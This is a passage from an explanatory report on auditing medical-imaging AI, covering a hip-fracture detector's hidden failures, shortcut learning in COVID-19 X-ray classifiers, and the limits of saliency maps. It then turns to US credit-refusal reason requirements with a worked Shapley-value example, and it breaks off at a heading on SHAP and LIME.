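A radiologist then looked at all ten errors. Abnormal bones seemed too common among them, so the team went back through the 400 X-rays and labeled every such case. They found six cases of either Paget's disease, which leaves bones enlarged and misshapen, or a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). The detector was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% overall.

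The detector also missed one plainly displaced fracture, which surprised the researchers. Liu and colleagues report that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. These happen when the finding is subtle, or when the reader doesn't search the whole image or stops after finding one abnormality. A computer doesn't tire of searching, but it can miss a break that a person would consider obvious. So even if a detector and a radiologist have equal error rates, their errors may harm different patients.

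The subgroup table did not show this miss, since the moderate and severe groups both scored 1.000. A fracture can score higher than almost every unbroken hip and still fall below the alert threshold.

To look for a cause, the auditors used saliency maps, heat maps that mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. The detector's output seemed to depend mainly on the inner edge of the femoral neck, the narrow section of bone below the ball. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a curve that radiologists also check for breaks. But the maps often left the outer edge unmarked, even when a fracture was visible there and the detector had correctly reported it. In the surprising miss, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form what could pass for an unbroken curve along the inner edge. The detector may have treated this curve as an intact Shenton's line.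 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, noting that a single error is weak evidence and that saliency maps have known failings.

An auditor could test such an idea by deliberately altering the inputs, which is the remaining kind of test in the framework. The auditor could edit X-rays so that the inner curve looked intact while the outer edge stayed broken, then see whether the detector's score fell. The hip study reports no such experiment, but researchers have used altered images to show that COVID-19 classifiers relied on shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

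Most of this work doesn't require access to the model's code. Liu and colleagues say that auditors can get most of the benefit from a web portal that accepts new cases and returns the system's outputs. So a regulator or hospital could run much of such an audit itself if it had suitable X-rays with reliable diagnoses and an expert to label them.

### Bad groups inside good averages

The abnormal bones are an example of hidden stratification, in which a system does well on average but badly on a group that nobody has labelled. Liu and colleagues give a starker example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its area under the curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 among patients with a chest drain (a tube that treats the condition), and 0.77 among those without one. The model had partly learned to detect the drain, so it performed worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

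Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate how much an average can hide. If a system has an overall sensitivity of *S*, and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

The worst case for a group is that every missed patient belongs to it. One commercial chest X-ray product averaged 84% sensitivity across published studies, in which 47% of the patients were women. Of 100 patients with the disease, it would miss 16. If all 16 were among the 47 women, it would have found only 31 of the women, or 66%. If a minority made up 14 of the 100, the product could miss all of them without changing the average. The calculation gives only the worst possible results and doesn't show that the product performs this badly for anyone.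 In the hip test, the detector missed nine fractures in total, and nine of the fractures in the test were subtle. Its overall sensitivity would have been the same if the nine it missed had been the subtle ones.

Software can help search for groups that nobody thought to label. In one common approach, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. A clustering program then sorts the images into groups, and the auditor looks for groups with unusually high error rates. A person still has to look at each of those groups and work out what, if anything, its images have in common.

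Related tools can reveal a risk before anyone has counted the errors. When Liu and colleagues plotted the main variations among brain scans from several sources, the scans clustered largely by site. If one site supplied most of the patients with a disease, a model trained on these scans could learn to recognise the site instead of the disease. Standardising the images reduced the differences.

Liu and colleagues consider these exploratory tools very useful for finding suspicious groups but not powerful enough to assess risk on their own. The software can group images by medically irrelevant features and can easily overlook a rare condition. Six abnormal hips among 400 might never form their own cluster, but a radiologist who knows what Paget's disease looks like needs only a few examples to become suspicious.

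### How much a small group can show

Suppose that a system makes no errors on *n* cases from some group. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, the solution is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

Thirty cases without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate as high as about 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, a regulator would need about 300 such cases. Only six of the fractures in the hip test were subtrochanteric (lower down the thigh bone). Even if the detector had found all six, it could still miss up to 39% of such fractures in future, by the exact formula.

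Large studies have the same problem once researchers divide them into subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 positive cases. Abnormal bones are even rarer. At the rate found in the Adelaide test, researchers would need about 20,000 X-rays to collect 300 hips with abnormal bones.

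Searching many groups carries the opposite risk, that some will look bad by chance. With 29 groups and the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, an auditor should expect one or two false alarms even if the system works equally well for everyone. In the breast-screening study, sensitivity on Siemens X-ray machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with human readers. That figure came from 35 cases, and its margin of error ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. The gap could reflect a real fault in the system or chance.

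The evidence for a weakness on abnormal bones is stronger. If ten errors fell at random among 400 X-rays, a group of six chosen in advance would contain three or more of them only about one time in 4,600. But the auditors defined this group after seeing the errors, and they combined two different bone problems to form it. The weakness is probably still real, because misshapen bones could plausibly cause trouble for a system trained on few of them. Its size is very uncertain, since three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

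Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply to such objections that an audit is meant to discover possible dangers, not to prove a statistical effect. That fairly defends using the results as a reason to investigate, and Liu and colleagues likewise advise auditors to confirm any suspicious group in a larger sample. But a maker cannot show that its system is safe for a group of patients by finding no problems in a handful of them.

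### What approval files contain

Most public files on approved devices contain little of this evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 60 (8.7%) reported performance separately for any group of patients. The share rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones. Twenty-nine summaries listed algorithm errors, such as false positives, among the device's risks.

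Other counts look higher partly because their criteria are less strict. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Of these studies, 28.7% included some information on sex groups and 23.2% on age groups. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* checked only whether the summaries for 168 devices from 2024 described the test participants. It found that 43.5% of the summaries gave participants' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity.

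In Japan, none of the approved radiology products covered by *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* had published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had published results by make of scanner. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

These studies cover only what regulators and companies publish. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) points out that the FDA may have considered the issue even if a summary doesn't mention it, because companies submit much more than the public sees. But a hospital choosing a product, or a patient's lawyer, still has to start from the public version. Medical journals don't supply much of the missing information either. Of the 545 published studies Walston and colleagues found that tested commercial radiology products, only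 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group. Newer studies were no more likely to report results by group.

More reporting of this kind would help, but it would not have exposed the hip detector's main weakness. These reviews mostly looked for results by sex, age and race. The Adelaide team's results by age and sex showed nothing unusual, and the team discovered the problem with abnormal bones by looking at the X-rays. A company could report results for every demographic group and still overlook patients with abnormal bones.

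Regulators are starting to ask for a wider range of groups. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, published a draft in April 2026. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) advises makers to:

- stress-test the model with noisy or unusual inputs, and have a team deliberately look for weaknesses;
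- track performance after release both overall and, "where feasible", by demographic group, disease subtype and hospital or other site;
- decide in advance what drop in performance, or gap between groups, would prompt an investigation;
- consider including subgroup performance and known limitations in the labelling.

Disease subtypes could include patients with abnormal bones, so the draft covers more than demographic groups. But the phrase "where feasible" makes it easy for makers to leave out rare groups, for which there is the least evidence. The draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so each country would have to decide whether to adopt any of it. IMDRF (2026) accepted comments until 11 July and said it would consider them before publishing a final version.

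### Acting on a list of failures

A regulator who knows how a system fails has options between approval and refusal, such as narrowing the permitted use. The hip detector already excludes hips with metal implants, which it cannot read. It identifies them automatically, and they made up 27% of the hips in the Adelaide records. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding deformed hips too if further monitoring confirms the problem, but someone would have to recognise the deformity before the detector ran. Liu and colleagues also worry that such exclusions could create a two-tier service, in which some patients never benefit from the technology.

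A warning is easier to introduce. Emergency doctors could learn not to rely on a negative result for a patient with Paget's disease. A warning about missed displaced fractures is harder to write, because the auditors found no condition that predicts when the detector will miss one. The only useful advice is to look at every X-ray, which reduces the time the detector saves.

Knowing the failure types also makes monitoring more useful, because a hospital can count errors in the suspect groups instead of waiting for the overall average to fall. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance and withdrawing the system immediately if it falls short. The 3/*n* problem applies again to rare groups, and a single hospital might wait years for enough cases. Pooling results from many hospitals would help.

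In court, the list could help show that the maker knew of a danger, as with the invented scan reader's chest-wall misses. A claimant could also use the Adelaide audit to argue that the maker of a different hip-fracture detector could have found the danger, since the Adelaide team found it by reading ten errors and relabelling 400 X-rays.

The missed displaced fracture would be a less straightforward case. The maker could reply that any radiologist would have spotted it. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that emergency departments often begin treatment before a radiologist has formally reported on the X-ray. The court would need to know who was supposed to look at the image, and when.

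The list also includes only failures that someone has seen. The Adelaide team had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the detector worked equally well across those groups. The ten errors they sorted all came from one hospital and did not include the ten fractures that the detector missed at Stanford at its original threshold.

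## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers: heat maps that revealed a flaw

The auditors in Adelaide used saliency maps to suggest why their detector had missed one broken hip, but they reported no test of that explanation. Researchers at the University of Washington tested the explanations they drew from their maps and found that COVID-19 classifiers relied heavily on features unrelated to the disease.

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Such a system might have helped hospitals that were short of laboratory tests, or caught infected patients who had tested negative. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network these teams had used and examined how it reached its answers.

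They expected trouble because the teams had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. Researchers call this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of the disease.

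The researchers assembled two datasets. They built Dataset I the way published studies had. They meant Dataset II to be fairer, because all its images came from the same region of Spain.

| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from scientific papers and websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

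A network trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from that dataset, but on Dataset II its area under the curve fell about halfway to the level of guessing. A network trained on Dataset II, the Spanish images, also did well on its own dataset and badly on the other.

Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared when the test counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see. DeGrave and colleagues created and audited hundreds of slightly different models for the version of the paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

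### How a saliency map is made

The network receives an X-ray as a long list of pixel brightnesses, *x*, and turns it into a score, *S*, for COVID-19. The simplest saliency map records how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

Software can calculate the gradient for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network, then colour the pixels with the largest values.

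Because the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, it can miss a feature that produced the score. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a hospital's text marker brightens from black to half brightness, then stays at 1 as the marker brightens further. On an X-ray with a fully bright marker, a slight change in brightness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the marker produced the whole score.

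A widely used refinement called Integrated Gradients deals with this problem. It starts from a reference image *x*′, often a black one, and changes it gradually into the real X-ray. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the total change in the pixel:

(*x* − *x*′) × ∫₀¹ [∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*] dα

Here α runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the real X-ray). In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1. The brightness also changes by 1, so the marker gets credit for the whole score.

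DeGrave and colleagues used an extension called Expected Gradients, which repeats this calculation with many reference images and averages the results. Their reference images were X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from the training data. Each map therefore showed which pixels made a patient's score differ from a typical uninfected patient's score.

Another popular method, Grad-CAM, works on the features in one of the network's last layers instead of on the pixels. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds the features together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map shows broad patches, not fine detail.

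### From a map to a test

Some maps marked the lungs, where a radiologist would look. But the maps also frequently marked the letters that technicians put on an X-ray to show left and right, and arrows that appeared only in images taken from publications. On one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, the most strongly marked areas were the bottom corners. On another, the only marked area was the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues think these areas reflected differences in how patients were positioned.

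The researchers then trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those in the COVID-19 group, and vice versa. One network edits the image while a second is trained to distinguish edited images from real ones. Each edit must also be reversible, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generator made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it often also added or removed text markers and altered the image borders. Because it had learned from the images and not from the classifiers, its edits showed which shortcuts were available but not which ones a classifier used. When the researchers ran the classifiers on the edited images, however, the predictions reliably changed.

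The most convincing evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped the text markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the infected patient's odds as much, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more. In another uninfected patient's X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 group, and the predicted odds rose about 700-fold.

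These figures describe single examples, so the effect on other X-rays could be much smaller. They are still better evidence than the maps, because the researchers changed one feature and measured what happened. The swap shows that the letter affected the answer. On the map, a bright letter in a dark corner could stand out partly because it is bright, since Expected Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference images.

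It is unclear whether any patient was harmed. Imaging Technology News reported that at least one of the systems, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave told the magazine that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because hospitals relied on laboratory tests and worried about liability.

### Shortcuts that survive an outside test

A regulator who saw a classifier lose half its performance on outside data could refuse approval without a heat map. The heat maps helped find the cause of the drop and also gave reasons to doubt the classifier's remaining performance.

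Some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. The researchers found similar differences in patient positioning in both datasets, and found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body on images from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, and that external validation alone may not expose a bad model.

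They also call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their study supports this less well, because they already suspected what might be wrong. They knew where the images came from, and an earlier study had found that a pneumonia detector relied on text in X-rays. A regulator reviewing an unfamiliar product may have no such suspicion.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

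A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input, redrawing the maps after each of the 17 steps. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its answers, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

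Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the positive and negative values soon lost any relation to those in the original map, but the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks. The method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, so the picture appears in the map even if the gradient is meaningless. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. A person judging by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations.

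*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of *Sanity Checks* depend on the task, so they do not settle which methods are sound. Guided Backpropagation passed the checks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Newer methods still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced a method called SplitLRP and applied the randomisation test to it. After the network's last three layers were randomised, the maps barely changed on two of three similarity measures (about 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match), but similarity fell to around 0.5 on the third. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

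### Flaws planted on purpose

A researcher can test whether explanations reveal an unknown flaw by using a network whose flaw the researcher knows but the person viewing the explanations does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such networks for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which the network used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

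The researchers then checked that the network had learned to rely on the tag. They added the tag to images that the network had placed in other age groups and counted how many it moved to the tagged group. They called a network "spurious" if it moved more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it moved less than 10% for every planted signal.

The table shows some results for the hand X-rays and the tag. Each score measures how similar two maps look, with 0.2 to 0.4 meaning weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

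| Method | Spurious network against ideal map, tag present | Normal network against ideal map, tag present | Spurious against normal network, no tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column is encouraging because the maps of a network that relies on the tag do mark it when it is in the picture. But the second column is not much lower, although the normal network ignores the tag. An investigator who saw the tag light up could wrongly conclude that a sound model relies on it, so a suspicious map needs a test like the marker swap.

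The last column simulates an investigator who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. A high score means the spurious network's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but three of the four scores are below 0.4, so the maps did differ. That difference would rarely help in practice, because the investigator would have no normal network for comparison and a map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the picture. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when it was present.

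Adebayo and colleagues got more direct evidence from a test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one group was warned about possible spurious signals. Among people who weren't warned, the median rating for a classifier that relied on such signals was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests whether a model relies on a concept that the user names.

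Identifying dog breeds is very different from a regulator's review, and radiologists might do better with X-rays. Researchers also disagree somewhat about the general conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way of comparing explanation methods and concluded that some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations.

More recent work has confirmed that heat maps cannot reveal some flaws. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in the training images and applied Grad-CAM to a test image that the network had misclassified. The map did not show the patch, because the test image did not contain it. They found the cause only by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it.

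Other shortcuts are in the image but invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray even where a person cannot see the difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that images with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, differed in sharpness and contrast. A classifier could exploit this, but sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heat map cannot mark it at a particular spot. The same test found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

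*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with explanation tools have repeatedly found hidden failures in accurate models. One technique sorts many saliency maps into clusters, which can reveal an odd strategy that nobody would notice in a few examples. Without such help, experts have to review large sets of maps by hand, according to *RoentMod* (2025).

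### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Another way to judge a map is to check whether it marks what a radiologist would. Researchers built a benchmark from Stanford X-rays to test seven kinds of saliency map this way. Two radiologists outlined each abnormality as a reference, and three others marked the same abnormalities independently. All seven kinds of map matched the reference outlines less well overall than the second group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM, generally the best of the seven, overlapped with the outlines 24% less than the radiologists' markings did. It had most difficulty with small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

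A poor match may mean either that the network used the wrong part of the image or that it used the right part and the map failed to reflect this, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria asked a more practical question in their November 2026 paper, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the US hospital that had supplied the uninfected patients for Dataset I, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

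On the Stanford benchmark, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. With the better network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the original hospital but 5% for thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

Depending on the network and hospital, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. The researchers tested whether measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest could separate these from correct reports. At the original hospital, this measure did about as well as guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.48 for the better network and 0.52 for the other. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score passed the threshold, did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the maps to a detector that already used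 confidence never raised its area under the curve by more than 0.011.

In Hanoi, 57% of the better network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by the maps slightly increased the share of false alarms. A rule based on maps from one hospital could therefore mislead staff at another.

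Concentration on the chest is a crude measure because a map that marks the wrong lung would score well. A radiologist might notice problems that this measure misses. But Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test on both networks, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still give no useful warning that an answer is wrong.

Heat maps from newer kinds of system have done no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested models that answer written questions about X-rays. They covered each image one small patch at a time, recorded how much the answer shifted, and compared the results with the heat map. For four of the five models in this comparison, patches that affected the answer more tended to be less prominent on the map, though the correlations were weak (−0.05 to −0.17) and close to zero on a second dataset. The fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had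 a positive correlation, but it hardly used the X-rays. It gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text.

These models were small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, but passing required only that their heat maps beat shuffled ones. One classifier's map had only 21% of its weight inside the radiologists' outlines.

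### Grounds to refuse and grounds to approve

Regulators do not see many explanations of this kind. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) reviewed 104 AI products for reading medical images that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. The largest group offered no explanation, mainly because most of the products only flag urgent cases for earlier review. Products that did explain their output usually marked a location with a box or a heat map.

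Developers still present such maps as reassurance. The makers of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, asked clinicians to review 100 of its heat maps. In 93% of them the map focused at least partly on the chest, and the clinicians rated the maps' plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5. But all 100 came from cases that the classifier had got right, so the review could not show whether the maps look different when it is wrong. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) also warns that a map can overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or processing, even if the model used other evidence.

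A heat map that highlights a text label on the X-ray can justify an investigation straight away, because no legitimate diagnosis depends on a label. If swapping the label then changes the classifier's answer, that one confirmed shortcut gives a regulator good grounds to refuse approval or demand new training data.

When a heat map highlights the lungs, the classifier may have recognised pneumonia there, or it may have responded to a particular scanner's contrast setting, which affects the whole image, including the lungs. The map shows which pixels influenced the classifier but not what it detected in them. Even if many maps look sensible, the next X-ray may contain a marker that none of the earlier ones had, and the classifier may respond to that instead.

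So a regulator should ask for the results of experiments as well as pictures. *RoentMod* makes such experiments easier by adding realistic signs of a disease to a healthy person's X-ray and measuring how a classifier's scores for various conditions change. If adding one disease raises the score for an unrelated one, the classifier is probably using a shortcut. The researchers also used saliency maps to check whether the added disease was driving the change.

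An experiment would also be better evidence than a heat map in a lawsuit. If a classifier cleared a patient who turned out to have COVID-19, an expert could replace the text marker on the patient's X-ray and see whether the classifier changed its answer. The patient could also argue that the developer should have foreseen the mistake, at least if the developer took its positive and negative images from separate sources after DeGrave and colleagues published their warning.

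## Refused credit in the United States: ranking the inputs that counted

Credit models use inputs that applicants can understand, such as income, debts and missed payments, unlike the individual pixels in a medical image. A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant which inputs counted most against it, and several companies sell explainability tools to help lenders identify them.

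### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later extended it to race, religion, age and other traits. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to provide a "statement of specific reasons", as O'Shaughnessy explains in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). The lender must give the principal reasons, and can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low.

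Under the official comments published with the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The comments suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Typical reasons are "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted.

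Legislators wanted the notices to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes in their files. They also hoped that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. O'Shaughnessy reports some disagreement about whether the notices work. An officer at one lender argued that having to explain decisions makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on. Other analysts think applicants can rarely act on the notices.

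The reasons for a refusal are easy to find with an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points for each input. Under one method the comments accept, the lender compares the applicant's points for each input with the average for all applicants and reports the inputs with the largest shortfalls. If an applicant scored 12 points for income against an average of 30, and 20 for debt against an average of 25, the lender would report income first. The comments also allow the lender to use the average for applicants who only just passed.

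Many machine-learning models do not assign separate points for income, because the effect of a low income depends on the applicant's debts and perhaps fifty other factors. Someone therefore has to decide how to divide the result among the inputs.

### What federal guidance still stands

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, used to have two circulars on this problem. Circular 2022-03 warned lenders that having technology too complicated to understand did not excuse a missing explanation. A footnote added that explanations from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough, which put many post hoc methods in doubt. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample form if none of those reasons was the real one.

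The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave the same general reasons for all of them, chiefly that it now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Both circulars appear in the CFPB's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*.

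The duty to give reasons is still in force, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by withdrawing its guidance on it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July, but left the section on reasons and its official comments unchanged. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give accurate, specific reasons, but it no longer has CFPB guidance on whether an approximation is enough. A court could read "accurately" as strictly as the CFPB once did. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in consumer lawsuits (NCLC, 2025).

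No federal agency approves credit models before lenders use them. The nearest equivalent is bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. From 2011 the main text was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. It advised banks to have independent staff challenge their models and to use several kinds of test, because one is rarely enough. O'Shaughnessy thought explainability tools suited this approach better than they suited Regulation B, since a bank could weigh several inconclusive results together.

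On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new text is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance still covers the testing and monitoring of models. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

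The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers ordinary statistical and machine-learning credit models. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

### Dividing a score between income and debt

The Shapley value is one way to divide a credit model's result among its inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a team's gains among its members. An analyst starts from the average score of a comparison group, then fills in the applicant's details one by one and records how much each changes the score. Because the change can depend on the order, the method averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

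For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

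Suppose a model uses only income and debt to estimate an applicant's chance of approval. The average for the comparison group is 0.50. Filling in only the applicant's income gives 0.40, only her debt gives 0.35, and both give 0.20, which is her actual score. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
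| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.125 | −0.175 |

The two values add up to −0.30, the gap between her score and the average. Debt accounts for more of that gap, so a lender using this method would give it as the main reason for the refusal.

Now suppose the lender compares her with people who earn more but also owe more. Her own details and the model are the same, so her score is still 0.20, but the other three figures change:

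| Inputs filled in | First comparison group | Second comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Debt only | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the second group, income lowers the score by 0.20 in either order and debt lowers it by 0.05. Income is now the main reason, so a woman who would have received a letter about her debts receives one about her income, although neither she nor the model has changed.

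Both calculations are correct. Her debts are high compared with the first group's and fairly normal compared with the second's. With only two inputs, the lender could list both and the order would hardly matter, but in a model with a hundred inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which four appear in the letter.

The comments to Regulation B let lenders that use scorecards compare a refused applicant with either all applicants or those who narrowly passed. The second comparison seems closer to what she wants to know, because it shows where she fell short of people who got the loan. But if she sues over the refusal letter, her expert and the lender's could use different comparison groups and correctly calculate different lists of reasons from the same model. A judge would have much more evidence to weigh if the lender had chosen its comparison group in advance and recorded why.

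### SHAP and LIME

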